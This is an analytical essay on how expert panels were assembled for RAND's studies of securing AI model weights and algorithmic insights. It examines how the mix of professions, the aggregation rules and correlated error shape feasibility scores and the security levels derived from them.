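# Choosing experts to judge attacks on AI developers: offense, defense, intelligence and vendors

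## What experts are asked to judge, and how their scores become security requirements

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold secrets that spies and criminals have good reason to steal. These include a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it. They also include algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building models, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. How much protection these secrets need depends on how likely different attackers are to get them, and nobody has the data to work that out by counting. Researchers therefore ask panels of experts to rate each route of attack, then turn the ratings into lists of security measures. A different panel might give different ratings, and so might lead to a different list for developers.

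The main worked example is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. It drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to algorithmic insights.

### Why counting does not work

Only a handful of cases are public. RAND (2024) knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the footnotes point to a Meta model and a Mistral model. The clearest case of stolen know-how is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who took thousands of pages of confidential material. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said the material covered the hardware and software that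 let Google's data centers train large models. They dated the first thefts to about 2022, some two years before the indictment. Ding was convicted of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but let the theft counts stand. Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) that Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day. Researchers therefore have one solid case of insider theft, but they can't tell from it how many others went unnoticed.

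IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. A company can extract a model's capabilities without copying its weights, so even if the accusation were proven, the case might not belong in a count of stolen weights.

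A longer list of cases would still understate what attackers can do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by such attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The list would probably understate the abilities of the strongest states most, and the most expensive security measures are meant to defend against those states.

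Pricing each attack could replace some expert opinion, but price is a poor guide to what an intelligence agency will do. It is a fair guide to what a criminal can afford. If a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop (RAND's illustration), criminals with less money can be ruled out. But a state that already maintains a stock of such tools pays far less than the full price each time it uses one.

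That leaves expert judgment, which is limited by what the experts have seen. The experts in the 2024 study largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, and they agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people by recruiting, bribing, threatening, deceiving or planting them. They seem to have disagreed mainly where there is little public evidence.

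### The secrets and the routes to them

Weights are worth stealing because a thief can use the model without paying to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. The thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. Theft is harder because the files run to terabytes and a developer can keep them on a few closely watched machines.

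Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to write down, and others take a few sentences. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism, part of the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen insight is useful only to thieves with the computers and engineers to apply it. For thieves who have both, it can be worth more than any single model because they can use it in every model they train afterwards.

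An attack vector is a distinct route an attacker can take toward the weights or insights. RAND lists 38 vectors toward weights, in nine categories that include unauthorized code, stolen credentials, physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. An attacker might exploit a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated, tamper with outside code that the developer builds into its software, or bribe an employee. The list for insights has 44.

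Experts helped decide which attack vectors went on the 2024 list before anyone scored them. A vector qualified if the researchers found evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real uses for which no public evidence existed. The last rule depends on experts who know of such undisclosed uses, so a panel without them could have produced a shorter list.

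### Five classes of attacker

Whether bribery is feasible depends on who is attempting it. RAND sorts attack operations into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe single operations rather than organizations, so a low-priority operation by a capable hacker group may count as OC2.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
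| OC1, amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has access and far fewer resources |
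| OC4, standard operation by a leading state institution | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

The budgets cover only the specific operation, not what the attacker already owns. An OC4 operation has at most $100,000 per person for the year, which would be a small budget if the team also had to build its tools from scratch.

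OC3 includes both a group of ten hackers with no existing access and a single senior researcher with a badge and a login. RAND put them in the same class because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, though the measures needed are partly different.

### What a feasibility score means

The experts estimated feasibility for each vector and each class on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80 percent. RAND gave the experts a definition of success so that they would all answer the same question, and most of the definition's clauses affect the scores.

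The score reflects a vector's chance of success in a single operation, but a state can try more than once. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations of OC4 size in a year. Suppose a vector has a 15 percent chance of success per attempt, which gives it a score of 1, and a state tries it on the same developer five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 56 percent. RAND's description of vectors with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" is therefore accurate for a single attempt but may not hold for repeated attempts over a year.

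The experts were to imagine the victim as an average technology company with only the security available to everyone, rather than an AI developer with its own security team. If an attack vector consisted of beating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they were to assume the victim had that defense.

An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if more steps remain. Taking over a company laptop counts only if it brings the attacker closer, which a laptop with no useful permissions doesn't. A score of 4 therefore means a 60 to 80 percent chance that the attack makes this kind of progress, not that the weights are stolen.

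The estimate also includes willingness. The expert has to judge whether the weakness exists in the victim's systems, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and the risk. An expert who gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, arrives at 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is a score of 1. Willingness may also best explain why military takeover scores only 2 for OC5. The most capable states have armies that could seize an office building, but the consequences presumably deter them.

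The instructions are inconsistent about which actor the scores describe. RAND's explanation of the scores says it is the actor in each class who is most capable of the attack, but the note under the score table refers to a single arbitrary actor from the class. The difference hardly matters for OC1 but could matter a lot for OC3, because an insider and an outside gang have very different chances of success with the same vector. Two experts who agreed on every fact could therefore still give different scores.

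The scores describe feasibility as of 2024, and RAND marked several vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very quickly. Model distillation (training a new model to imitate another one's outputs) scored 2 for OC4. If the US agencies are right about the six companies, that score may already be too low.

### From score to requirement

RAND pairs the five attacker classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a set of protective measures meant to stop the class with the same number, and includes all the measures in the levels below it. A measure against an attack vector first appears in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector.

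Side-channel attacks recover secrets from physical traces such as a machine's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. The panel scored them 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 through OC5. By its rough estimate, ten professional criminals with $1 million have at most a 20 percent chance of getting closer to the weights this way, while a standard state operation (OC4) has a 20 to 40 percent chance. Because OC4 is the first class to score above 1, the countermeasures start at SL4, and a developer aiming for SL3 can leave them out. At SL4, RAND asks for weight storage that resists eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on emissions. SL5 adds stronger measures, such as injected noise and deliberate time delays.

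The same rule places vectors at every level:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures enter at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting a single unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

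Across the whole score table, the rule puts 10 vectors at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and 1 at SL5. It depends only on whether a score is above 1, so bribery, which gets a 4 for OC3, and eavesdropping, which gets a 2, both enter at SL3. A close vote can decide whether a score is 1 or 2. RAND singled out side-channel attacks as one of two vectors that drew many differing opinions.

Besides applying this rule, RAND weighed how measures interact and how many independent layers of defense a system needs, and revised each level in further rounds with the experts. The experts therefore influenced the levels both through their scores and through direct comments on the measures. RAND offers the levels as a rough, nonbinding blueprint for developers, whose voluntary safety policies call for stronger security for more capable models. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for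 four and SL5 for eight, and RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Structured expert elicitation is a procedure for getting usable estimates from people who know different things. Everyone answers the same fixed questions, separately at first so that the most senior or most confident person doesn't influence the others' answers. They then discuss their reasons, often after seeing the group's results, and may revise their answers. Finally, the organizers combine the answers using a stated method. Stating the method matters because the average and median of the same answers can give different scores.

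The 2024 study followed much of this pattern. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on tentative scores in later rounds, and met in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to prioritize scores they thought were wrong. RAND combined the answers more loosely. Some experts offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a calculated average. The researchers also set aside claims that existing evidence directly disputed. Both choices are defensible, but an outsider could not recompute the table even with the full set of answers.

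Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had each expert complete a structured assessment before the workshop, rating every vector as feasible or not. The researchers then aggregated the ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A 3 on that scale presumably means the panel was divided, whereas a 3 in the 2024 table means roughly even odds of success.

Procedure of this kind governs how experts answer and leaves open who they are. The people a panel might draw on fall into a few professional groups:

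- Offensive operators break into systems, or used to, either for a state or as hired testers.
- Defenders protect systems, detect intrusions and respond to them.
- Intelligence officers have collected or analyzed secret information for a state.
- Insider-threat specialists study, prevent or investigate harm by people who have legitimate access.
- Security vendors are companies that sell security products, testing or advice, and their staff often sit on panels as industry experts.
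- AI company staff work for the developers whose secrets are at stake, in security or in other senior roles.

The groups overlap. For example, a former state hacker who now runs a testing firm belongs to both the offense and vendor groups, and possibly to the intelligence group.

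## Who sat on the two RAND panels

RAND grouped the 32 experts in its 2024 study partly by employer and partly by specialty, so its categories only roughly match the professional groups above.

| Group in the 2024 study | People | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 | 25% |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 | 19% |
| National security government staff who specialize in information security | 6 | 19% |
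| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 | 19% |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations | 4 | 13% |
| Insider-threat experts | 2 | 6% |

"Frontier AI companies" here means the developers of the most capable models. Eighteen of the 32 experts, or 56 percent, worked for such a company or had done so in the past, and 14 of those still worked at one. RAND mentions no security role for ten of the 18. Just under a third of the panel therefore seems to have been there for its knowledge of AI, or of the companies, rather than of attacks. (In its conclusion RAND gives the number of experts as 31. Whichever group the missing person came from, the share with company ties would stay between 55 and 58 percent.)

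RAND does not list offensive operators as a separate group. Some of the six government staff may have broken into foreign systems professionally, and some of the industry experts may have worked as hired testers, but RAND gives no count of either. This omission is odd because, at SL4, RAND wants a developer's security team to include at least ten people with hands-on experience of state-level attackers, covering both offense and defense. A reader can't tell whether the panel that helped write this requirement would have met it. The omission matters because, as RAND warns, even some senior security experts don't know about certain offensive tools or assume that they can't work, especially the tools of well-funded states.

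The panel also seems to have had few specialists in attacks that don't start at a keyboard. Only the two insider-threat experts had a listed specialty in human behavior, although five of the 38 attack vectors are human intelligence. Another ten vectors involve physical access or supply chains, and RAND lists no group of specialists in either. Individual experts may well have known these subjects, since a security chief at an AI company also has to think about physical security and suppliers, but RAND's categories don't show how many did.

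### How 32 people produced one table

The panel had 32 people, but fewer of them contributed to any one score. RAND chose its interview questions to suit each expert and sometimes left questions out, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND does not publish how many commented on each vector. If each expert had commented on ten of the 38, the average vector would have received about eight opinions (32 × 10 ÷ 38), with perhaps 20 for a familiar one like stolen passwords and three for an unusual one like side-channel attacks.

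Matching questions to expertise is sensible, because a specialist in encryption may have nothing useful to say about bribery. But each vector therefore had its own small panel, and the shares in the table above don't describe any of them. The score for bribery might rest mainly on the two insider-threat experts and a few government staff, or instead on security staff from AI companies, who were the largest group.

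The order of the interviews probably mattered as well, because later experts saw the tentative scores. People who see a number before they answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring, so the experts who supplied the initial estimates may have had more influence than those who reacted to them. RAND also asked its interviewees whom else it should talk to, so early experts could influence who later reviewed the tentative scores. RAND does not report which experts it interviewed first.

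RAND's advice to concentrate on scores that seemed wrong saved the experts time and was a good way to find errors, but it makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose ten experts review a vector with a tentative score of 2. Seven would also give it a 2, and three would give it a 4. If all ten answer, the average is 2.6, which rounds to 3. If only the three who disagree answer, the average is still 2.6 if the researchers count silence as agreement, but it is 4 if they count silence as no opinion. If the seven actually had no opinion, though, counting their silence as agreement gives the tentative score support that nobody expressed. RAND doesn't explain how it interpreted silence.

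Discarding expert claims that the evidence contradicts could also bias the scores. RAND's example is an expert who calls an attack vector infeasible for a class of attacker that has already used it several times. This rule can raise scores much more easily than lower them, because a documented attack shows that something is possible, but there is no comparable way to document that an intelligence agency can't do something, particularly when most of its operations stay secret.

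A score of 1, or "infeasible," is consistent with a few known successes if attackers failed many more times. If the researchers discarded 1s simply because successes existed, some vectors may have moved up to 2, and the countermeasures would start at a lower security level than the experts' estimates implied. RAND does not report how often it applied the rule.

Last, experts attended in-person workshops, where they could argue with each other directly and suggest further changes. RAND does not say how many people attended or what their professions were. The authors, five from RAND and one from a security company, then had to turn the experts' ranges and remarks into scores on a five-point scale. The scores therefore partly reflect the authors' own judgment, which a count of the interviewees does not capture.

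### Where the 2024 experts agreed and where they differed

The experts largely agreed about the ordinary digital attacks, which make up 15 of the 38 vectors. The exception was direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a steady supply of software flaws unknown to the vendor. Only a few attackers have anything like that, and the experts disagreed about it as much as they did about side-channel attacks.

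Another 18 vectors fall into the disputed categories. These include physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and what RAND calls nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and reaching machines with no internet connection. RAND points out that these subjects lie outside digital security, get little attention from academic researchers or involve attacks that few groups carry out. The remaining five vectors are specific to AI, and most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible they were.

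The experts agreed more about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, than about the stronger ones, and the security levels followed a similar pattern. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain. At SL3 they argued about details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 their disagreements were more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

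The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Experts had a similar disagreement about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These disputes are partly about what a company should give up, which experts can't settle with knowledge of attacks alone.

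The experts came to agree that insiders are a serious risk that deserves a lot of effort. This is compatible with their varied answers on human intelligence, since they could agree that a threat is serious and still disagree about how often a particular attacker would succeed with a particular method.

Panel makeup can matter most where experts disagree. If their scores for a vector range from 1 to 5, the result depends on whom the researchers asked. Profession matters only if the disagreement is between professions. If defenders disagree with each other as much as they disagree with intelligence officers, replacing one with the other doesn't change the score on average, and the remedy is a larger panel rather than a different mix of professions. RAND doesn't report whether the 2024 disagreements followed professional lines, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report one in 2026, over physical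 security, that did.

The effect of a different panel on the requirements also depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Candidate placement, in which an attacker trains someone to win a job at the developer, scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for OC1 through OC5. The OC4 and OC5 scores involve both a disputed kind of attack and the most disputed classes of attacker. Even so, a more skeptical panel would have had to lower the OC4 score by two points to move the countermeasures from SL4 to SL5. Side-channel attacks scored 2 for OC4, so lowering that score by one point would have been enough.

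Experts can agree and still be wrong. Those who have seen the same kinds of attack can overlook the same things, and more than half of this panel had ties to the same small group of companies. The panel's agreement on digital attacks is still fairly reassuring, because it can be checked against many public cases.

### The 2026 panel

For their study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 people and sorted them by subject instead of employer. The right-hand column below shows which specialties the researchers used as labels when analyzing the discussions.

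| Expertise | People | Used as a role label |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | 4 | Yes |
| Security leadership | 4 | Yes |
| Human intelligence attacks | 3 | No |
| Hardware security | 3 | Yes |
| Security product management | 2 | Yes |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | No |
| Radio-frequency and over-the-air attacks | 1 | No |
| AI research | 1 | Yes |
| AI safety | 1 | Yes |

Some participants had more than one area of expertise, but the counts add up to 20, so the researchers seem to have counted each person under only one.

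Two weeks before the workshop, participants received worksheets for rating attack vectors and security measures. The two-day workshop took place in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten people attended in person and the other ten contributed asynchronously. The researchers also held eight 45-minute online interviews. They call these follow-ups, which suggests that the interviewees came from the same 20 people, though they don't quite state this.

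This panel had more specialists in the subjects that divided the 2024 experts. Three of the 20 (15 percent) specialized in human intelligence attacks, compared with two insider-threat experts among 32 in 2024. Others specialized in hardware, supply chains and radio attacks. Only two came from AI research or AI safety. But a specialist in "human intelligence attacks" could be a former case officer who recruited agents or a corporate investigator who catches them, and the two may see bribery quite differently.

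Sorting the 20 by subject also makes it impossible to tell how many came from AI developers, governments or security vendors, so there is no 2026 equivalent of the 18 out of 32. At least some AI company staff seem to have contributed, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute certain worries to security practitioners at frontier AI companies. They also sought comments on the draft from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, but don't report how many responded.

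The researchers labeled statements in their notes and transcripts by the speaker's professional role. None of the six labels covered human intelligence, supply chains or radio attacks. The researchers explain that they applied role labels only to people who joined the workshop or gave an interview, not to those who had only filled in worksheets. Taken at face value, this means that all three human intelligence specialists only filled in worksheets. But one or more of them may have joined the workshop or given an interview and been labeled under a second specialty.

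This matters because workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority. If the labels reflect who was there, that view came largely from engineers, security leaders and other nonspecialists. They may well be right, and the three specialists' worksheets still counted toward the ratings. But the specialists' reasons, which would help a developer decide what to do about bribery or elicitation, would be missing from the analysis.

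### Two loose ends in the 2026 scores

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their rating scale in two ways. According to the methods chapter, experts gave binary ratings, which the researchers later converted to a five-point scale. The chapter on attack vectors describes experts rating feasibility from 1 to 5, using the same method as in 2024. Most likely, the experts gave binary answers and the later chapter describes the converted scores, but the appendix on methods doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

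The two scales can give very different results. If all 20 experts put an attack's chance of success at 30 percent, each of them would score it 2 on the 2024 scale, and the panel's score would also be 2. If they could only answer "feasible" or "not feasible", all 20 might choose "not feasible", producing the lowest possible score, or all 20 might decide that 30 percent is enough, producing the highest. A binary score also depends only on how many experts choose each answer, so three specialists who were certain that an attack would work would count the same as three people who were guessing.

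Seeing the scores might help, but they don't appear in the report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about dividing secrets into separate compartments. None of the report's tables contains the scores, and the web page where it was released on July 20, 2026 mentions no separate file. Readers instead get a description in words. For example, the experts considered exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees feasible routes even for OC1 attackers, but thought weak attackers would find it much harder to tamper with hardware supplies.

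### What remains undisclosed

The most important omission from both reports is a breakdown of scores by professional group. Without it, outsiders can't check whether offensive operators rated an attack higher than defenders did, or whether AI company staff rated it lower than everyone else. Both reports also omit the number of experts behind each score, the spread of their answers, and the number of people who declined to take part. The 2024 report acknowledges 18 experts by name but doesn't identify their groups, and others chose to stay anonymous.

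Confidentiality justifies some of this. The 2026 participants spoke on the understanding that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, and a separate score for the panel's only supply chain specialist would reveal that person's answers. This concern is weaker for larger groups, such as the eight AI company security staff in 2024. In 2026 the researchers had labels for professional role and "personal interest", so they could presumably have compared at least some of the groups in the discussions.

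Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted another group on AI developer security for *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed industry leaders, government officials and other experts, then held a workshop. Their summary gives a total of more than 20 people but no count for each profession. The participants ranked areas of work by importance and cost-effectiveness, and ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important. They did not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

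The SL5 Task Force, a larger effort, is drafting a technical standard for SL5. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it describes about 50 participants in an executive track and a technical track. They include decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, data center operators, chip suppliers and security researchers, again without numbers for each group. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that more than 100 security engineering specialists from AI companies, the US intelligence community and the wider field are involved in the SL5 work.

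These efforts also share people. Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols, whom RAND thanked as experts in 2024, co-wrote the study by Gekker and colleagues with several RAND researchers who worked on one or both of the feasibility studies. This overlap may partly explain any similar conclusions the projects reach.

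## How the mix of experts changes a score

With little more than averages, outsiders can work out how much the choice of experts could have affected RAND's scores, though they can't check how much it did. Swapping one person is sometimes enough to add or remove a security requirement, but there are also cases where replacing half the panel would change nothing.

### The weighted mean

A panel's mean is each group's own mean multiplied by that group's share of the answers, summed over the groups:

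panel mean = (share of group A × mean of group A) + (share of group B × mean of group B) + …

Suppose offensive operators rate an attack vector 4 on average and defenders rate it 2 (both numbers are invented). If operators give a quarter of the answers and defenders give the rest, the panel mean is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. If operators give half, it is 3. The mix matters only when the groups' averages differ. The panel mean changes by the gap between those averages times the change in either group's share of the answers, which here is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

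The shares are based on answers and can differ a lot from shares of people. An expert who skips a question has no weight on it, however prominent they are in the list of participants.

*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* compares vascular surgeons with the other physicians on a RAND panel about surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 221 clinical situations, the surgeons rated the necessity of surgery at 6.8 on average, and the other physicians rated it at 5.8. With that one-point gap, raising the surgeons' share of the panel from one third to two thirds would raise the mean rating by about 0.33. According to the study, a panel's summary ratings can hide marked disagreement between well-defined groups of practitioners.

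The closest measurement in security compares two whole panels of cybersecurity experts, who estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI models of varying ability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses these data, which come from an earlier study. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and one panel's were systematically lower. Each score on RAND's 2024 scale covers 20 points, so a difference of that size would cover most of one score.

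That doesn't show that profession caused the difference, because panels also differ by chance. Suppose the scores given by members of one profession have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 1 point. The mean scores of two panels of eight drawn at random from that profession would then typically differ by about half a point (√(2/8) = 0.5). With panels that small, it would be hard to tell whether a half-point difference came from the mix of professions or from chance.

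### One expert at the threshold

Under the placement rule, any score above 1 requires countermeasures. If RAND's scores were exactly the experts' mean ratings rounded to the nearest whole number, the cutoff for requiring a measure would be a mean of 1.5.

Replacing one expert on a panel can change a score even when the evidence about the attack is the same and nobody has changed their mind. Suppose ten experts on a hypothetical panel rate a vector for OC3. Six say 1 and four say 2, so the mean is 1.4, which rounds to 1, and a developer aiming for SL3 can leave the countermeasures out. If one of the six is replaced by someone from another profession who says 2, the mean becomes 1.5, which rounds to 2, and SL3 then includes the countermeasures.

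The number of experts who must be replaced to reach the line is the panel's size times its average score's distance from the line, divided by the difference between the outgoing and incoming experts' scores. In the example, that is 10 × 0.1 ÷ 1 = 1. If all ten experts had given a score of 1, reaching the line would have taken five replacements who gave a 2, or two who gave a 4 (10 × 0.5 ÷ 3 = 1.7, rounded up).

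Readers can't tell from a published score how close the panel was to the cutoff for a requirement. A score of 2, such as the one for side-channel attacks by OC4, could come from any mean between 1.5 and 2.5. At 1.5, replacing one expert who said 2 with one who says 1 would remove the requirement. At 2.4, in a panel of ten, all ten would have to be replaced by people who rate the attack one point lower. RAND's loose way of combining answers makes the distance from the cutoff even harder to guess.

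The scale can also exaggerate small differences. An expert who puts the chance of success at 19 percent gives a score of 1, while one who puts it at 21 percent gives a 2, the same score as an expert who puts it at 39 percent. Two professions with almost identical views can therefore differ by a full point if their estimates fall on either side of 20 percent.

### Two specialists among 32

The 2024 panel had 32 people in six groups, one of which consisted of two insider-threat specialists. Suppose both specialists rate a vector 5 and the other 30 people all rate it 2. The answers are invented, and the result depends on whose answers count and how much:

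| How the answers are combined | If the other 30 say 2 | If the other 30 say 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 32 people counts equally | 2.19, rounds to 2 | 1.25, rounds to 1 |
| Each of the six groups counts equally | 2.5, rounds to 3 | 1.67, rounds to 2 |
| Only the two specialists and four others answer | 3 | 2.33, rounds to 2 |

In the middle column, the published score changes but the requirement doesn't, because every result is above 1. In the right-hand column, counting people equally gives a score of 1, which excludes the countermeasures, while the other two methods include them.

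The scores differ because each specialist's share of the total weight changes. It is 1/32 when people count equally, 1/12 when groups count equally, and 1/6 when only six people answer. So few answers could easily have come in on the questions about bribery, since most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and a list of participants wouldn't show how many answered each question.

Counting groups equally requires someone to decide what a group is. Three of RAND's six groups consisted of current or former AI company staff. A researcher could reasonably merge those three, which would leave four groups and raise the score in the middle column from 2.5 to 2.75, or split the government staff into former attackers and former defenders, which would lower it to 2.43.

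### Yes-or-no votes

When experts vote only "feasible" or "not feasible", makeup has an even more direct effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted votes of this kind to a five-point scale without giving a formula. The simplest conversion is

score = 1 + 4 × share of experts who vote yes

so that a panel with no yes votes gives 1 and a unanimous yes gives 5. The score is then just the share of yes-voters on the panel, written in different units.

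Suppose every expert with an intelligence background votes yes on a vector and every expert with a conventional cybersecurity background votes no. With five intelligence experts and 15 cybersecurity experts, the score is 2. If those numbers are reversed, it is 4, so the score depends on who was invited and not on the attack. These votes are invented and deliberately extreme, but the real 2026 experts did divide roughly along these lines over whether advanced physical security was worthwhile.

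The mix of experts can also affect a score twice, because the 2026 experts judged both how feasible attacks were and how well security measures would work. The researchers compared the two judgments in "gap scores" to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 percent of offensive operators think an attack is feasible and 40 percent think the proposed measures would stop it, while for defenders the figures are 40 and 80 percent. If the gap is a simple subtraction, a panel of five operators and 15 defenders has 50 percent who consider the attack feasible and 70 percent who consider the measures adequate. The gap is −20 points, so the security level looks stronger than it needs to be. With 15 operators and five defenders, the gap is +20 points and the same level looks too weak. This double effect would occur whenever one group rated attacks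 as more feasible and defenses as less effective than the other group did, which seems plausible.

### Why 18 colleagues can be worth two

The mix of experts affects both their average score and how much it can be trusted. Averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If 18 people learned about a kind of attack from the same incident reports, and the reports missed most cases, all 18 will probably rate the attack too low, making their average too low as well.

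Statisticians describe shared error with a correlation, r. At r = 0, one expert's error gives no hint of another's. At r = 1, everyone makes exactly the same error. In the simplest case the experts are all equally accurate, none leans high or low across questions in general, and every pair has the same r. The variance of the mean's error, meaning its average squared size, is then

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

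where n is the number of experts and σ² is the variance of a single expert's error. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, uses this result, which goes back to work by Winkler in 1981. With m fully independent experts the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the real panel is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". In this simple case, the limit is 1 ÷ r. The table shows how quickly a panel approaches it, using values of r chosen only for illustration.

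| Experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At r = 0.5, 18 colleagues are worth 1.9 independent experts (18 ÷ 9.5), and adding more colleagues could never bring the total above 2. The 2024 panel also had 18 people with past or present ties to AI companies, but 0.5 is not an estimate of r for them. Researchers would need questions with known answers to measure r, and nobody knows the true success rates of secret operations. The 18 also came from different companies and did different jobs, which should make their errors less alike.

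Recruiting from several professions helps if their errors differ. Take six people, two from each of three groups, with an invented r of 0.5 within a group and 0.1 between groups. There are three pairs of colleagues and 12 pairs of people from different groups, and each pair counts twice in the variance of the mean:

σ² × (6 + 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 12 × 0.1) ÷ 36 = 0.317σ²

On these assumptions, the six-person panel is worth 1 ÷ 0.317, or about 3.2 independent experts, well above the 1.9 from 18 colleagues. Adding 12 more people from the same three professions would raise the figure only to 3.8, while choosing six people from six different professions would raise it to 4.0. The calculation also assumes that people from the new professions know as much about the question as the others do, which is doubtful for something like emissions from a chip.

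Shared error can even make a larger group less likely to get close to the truth. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020), 105 students guessed the number of candies in a jar that held 636. Their average was 531, which is 16.5 percent too low. The researchers then drew thousands of smaller groups at random from the same guesses. Groups of five had the best chance of landing within 5 percent of the truth, at 14 percent. Groups of 20 or more did worse than one student picked at random, because the averages of larger groups clustered more tightly around the wrong number. When 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip, a task they were good at, larger groups did better. A security panel has no way to check its estimate against the true answer, so it can't easily tell whether adding experts would help or hurt.

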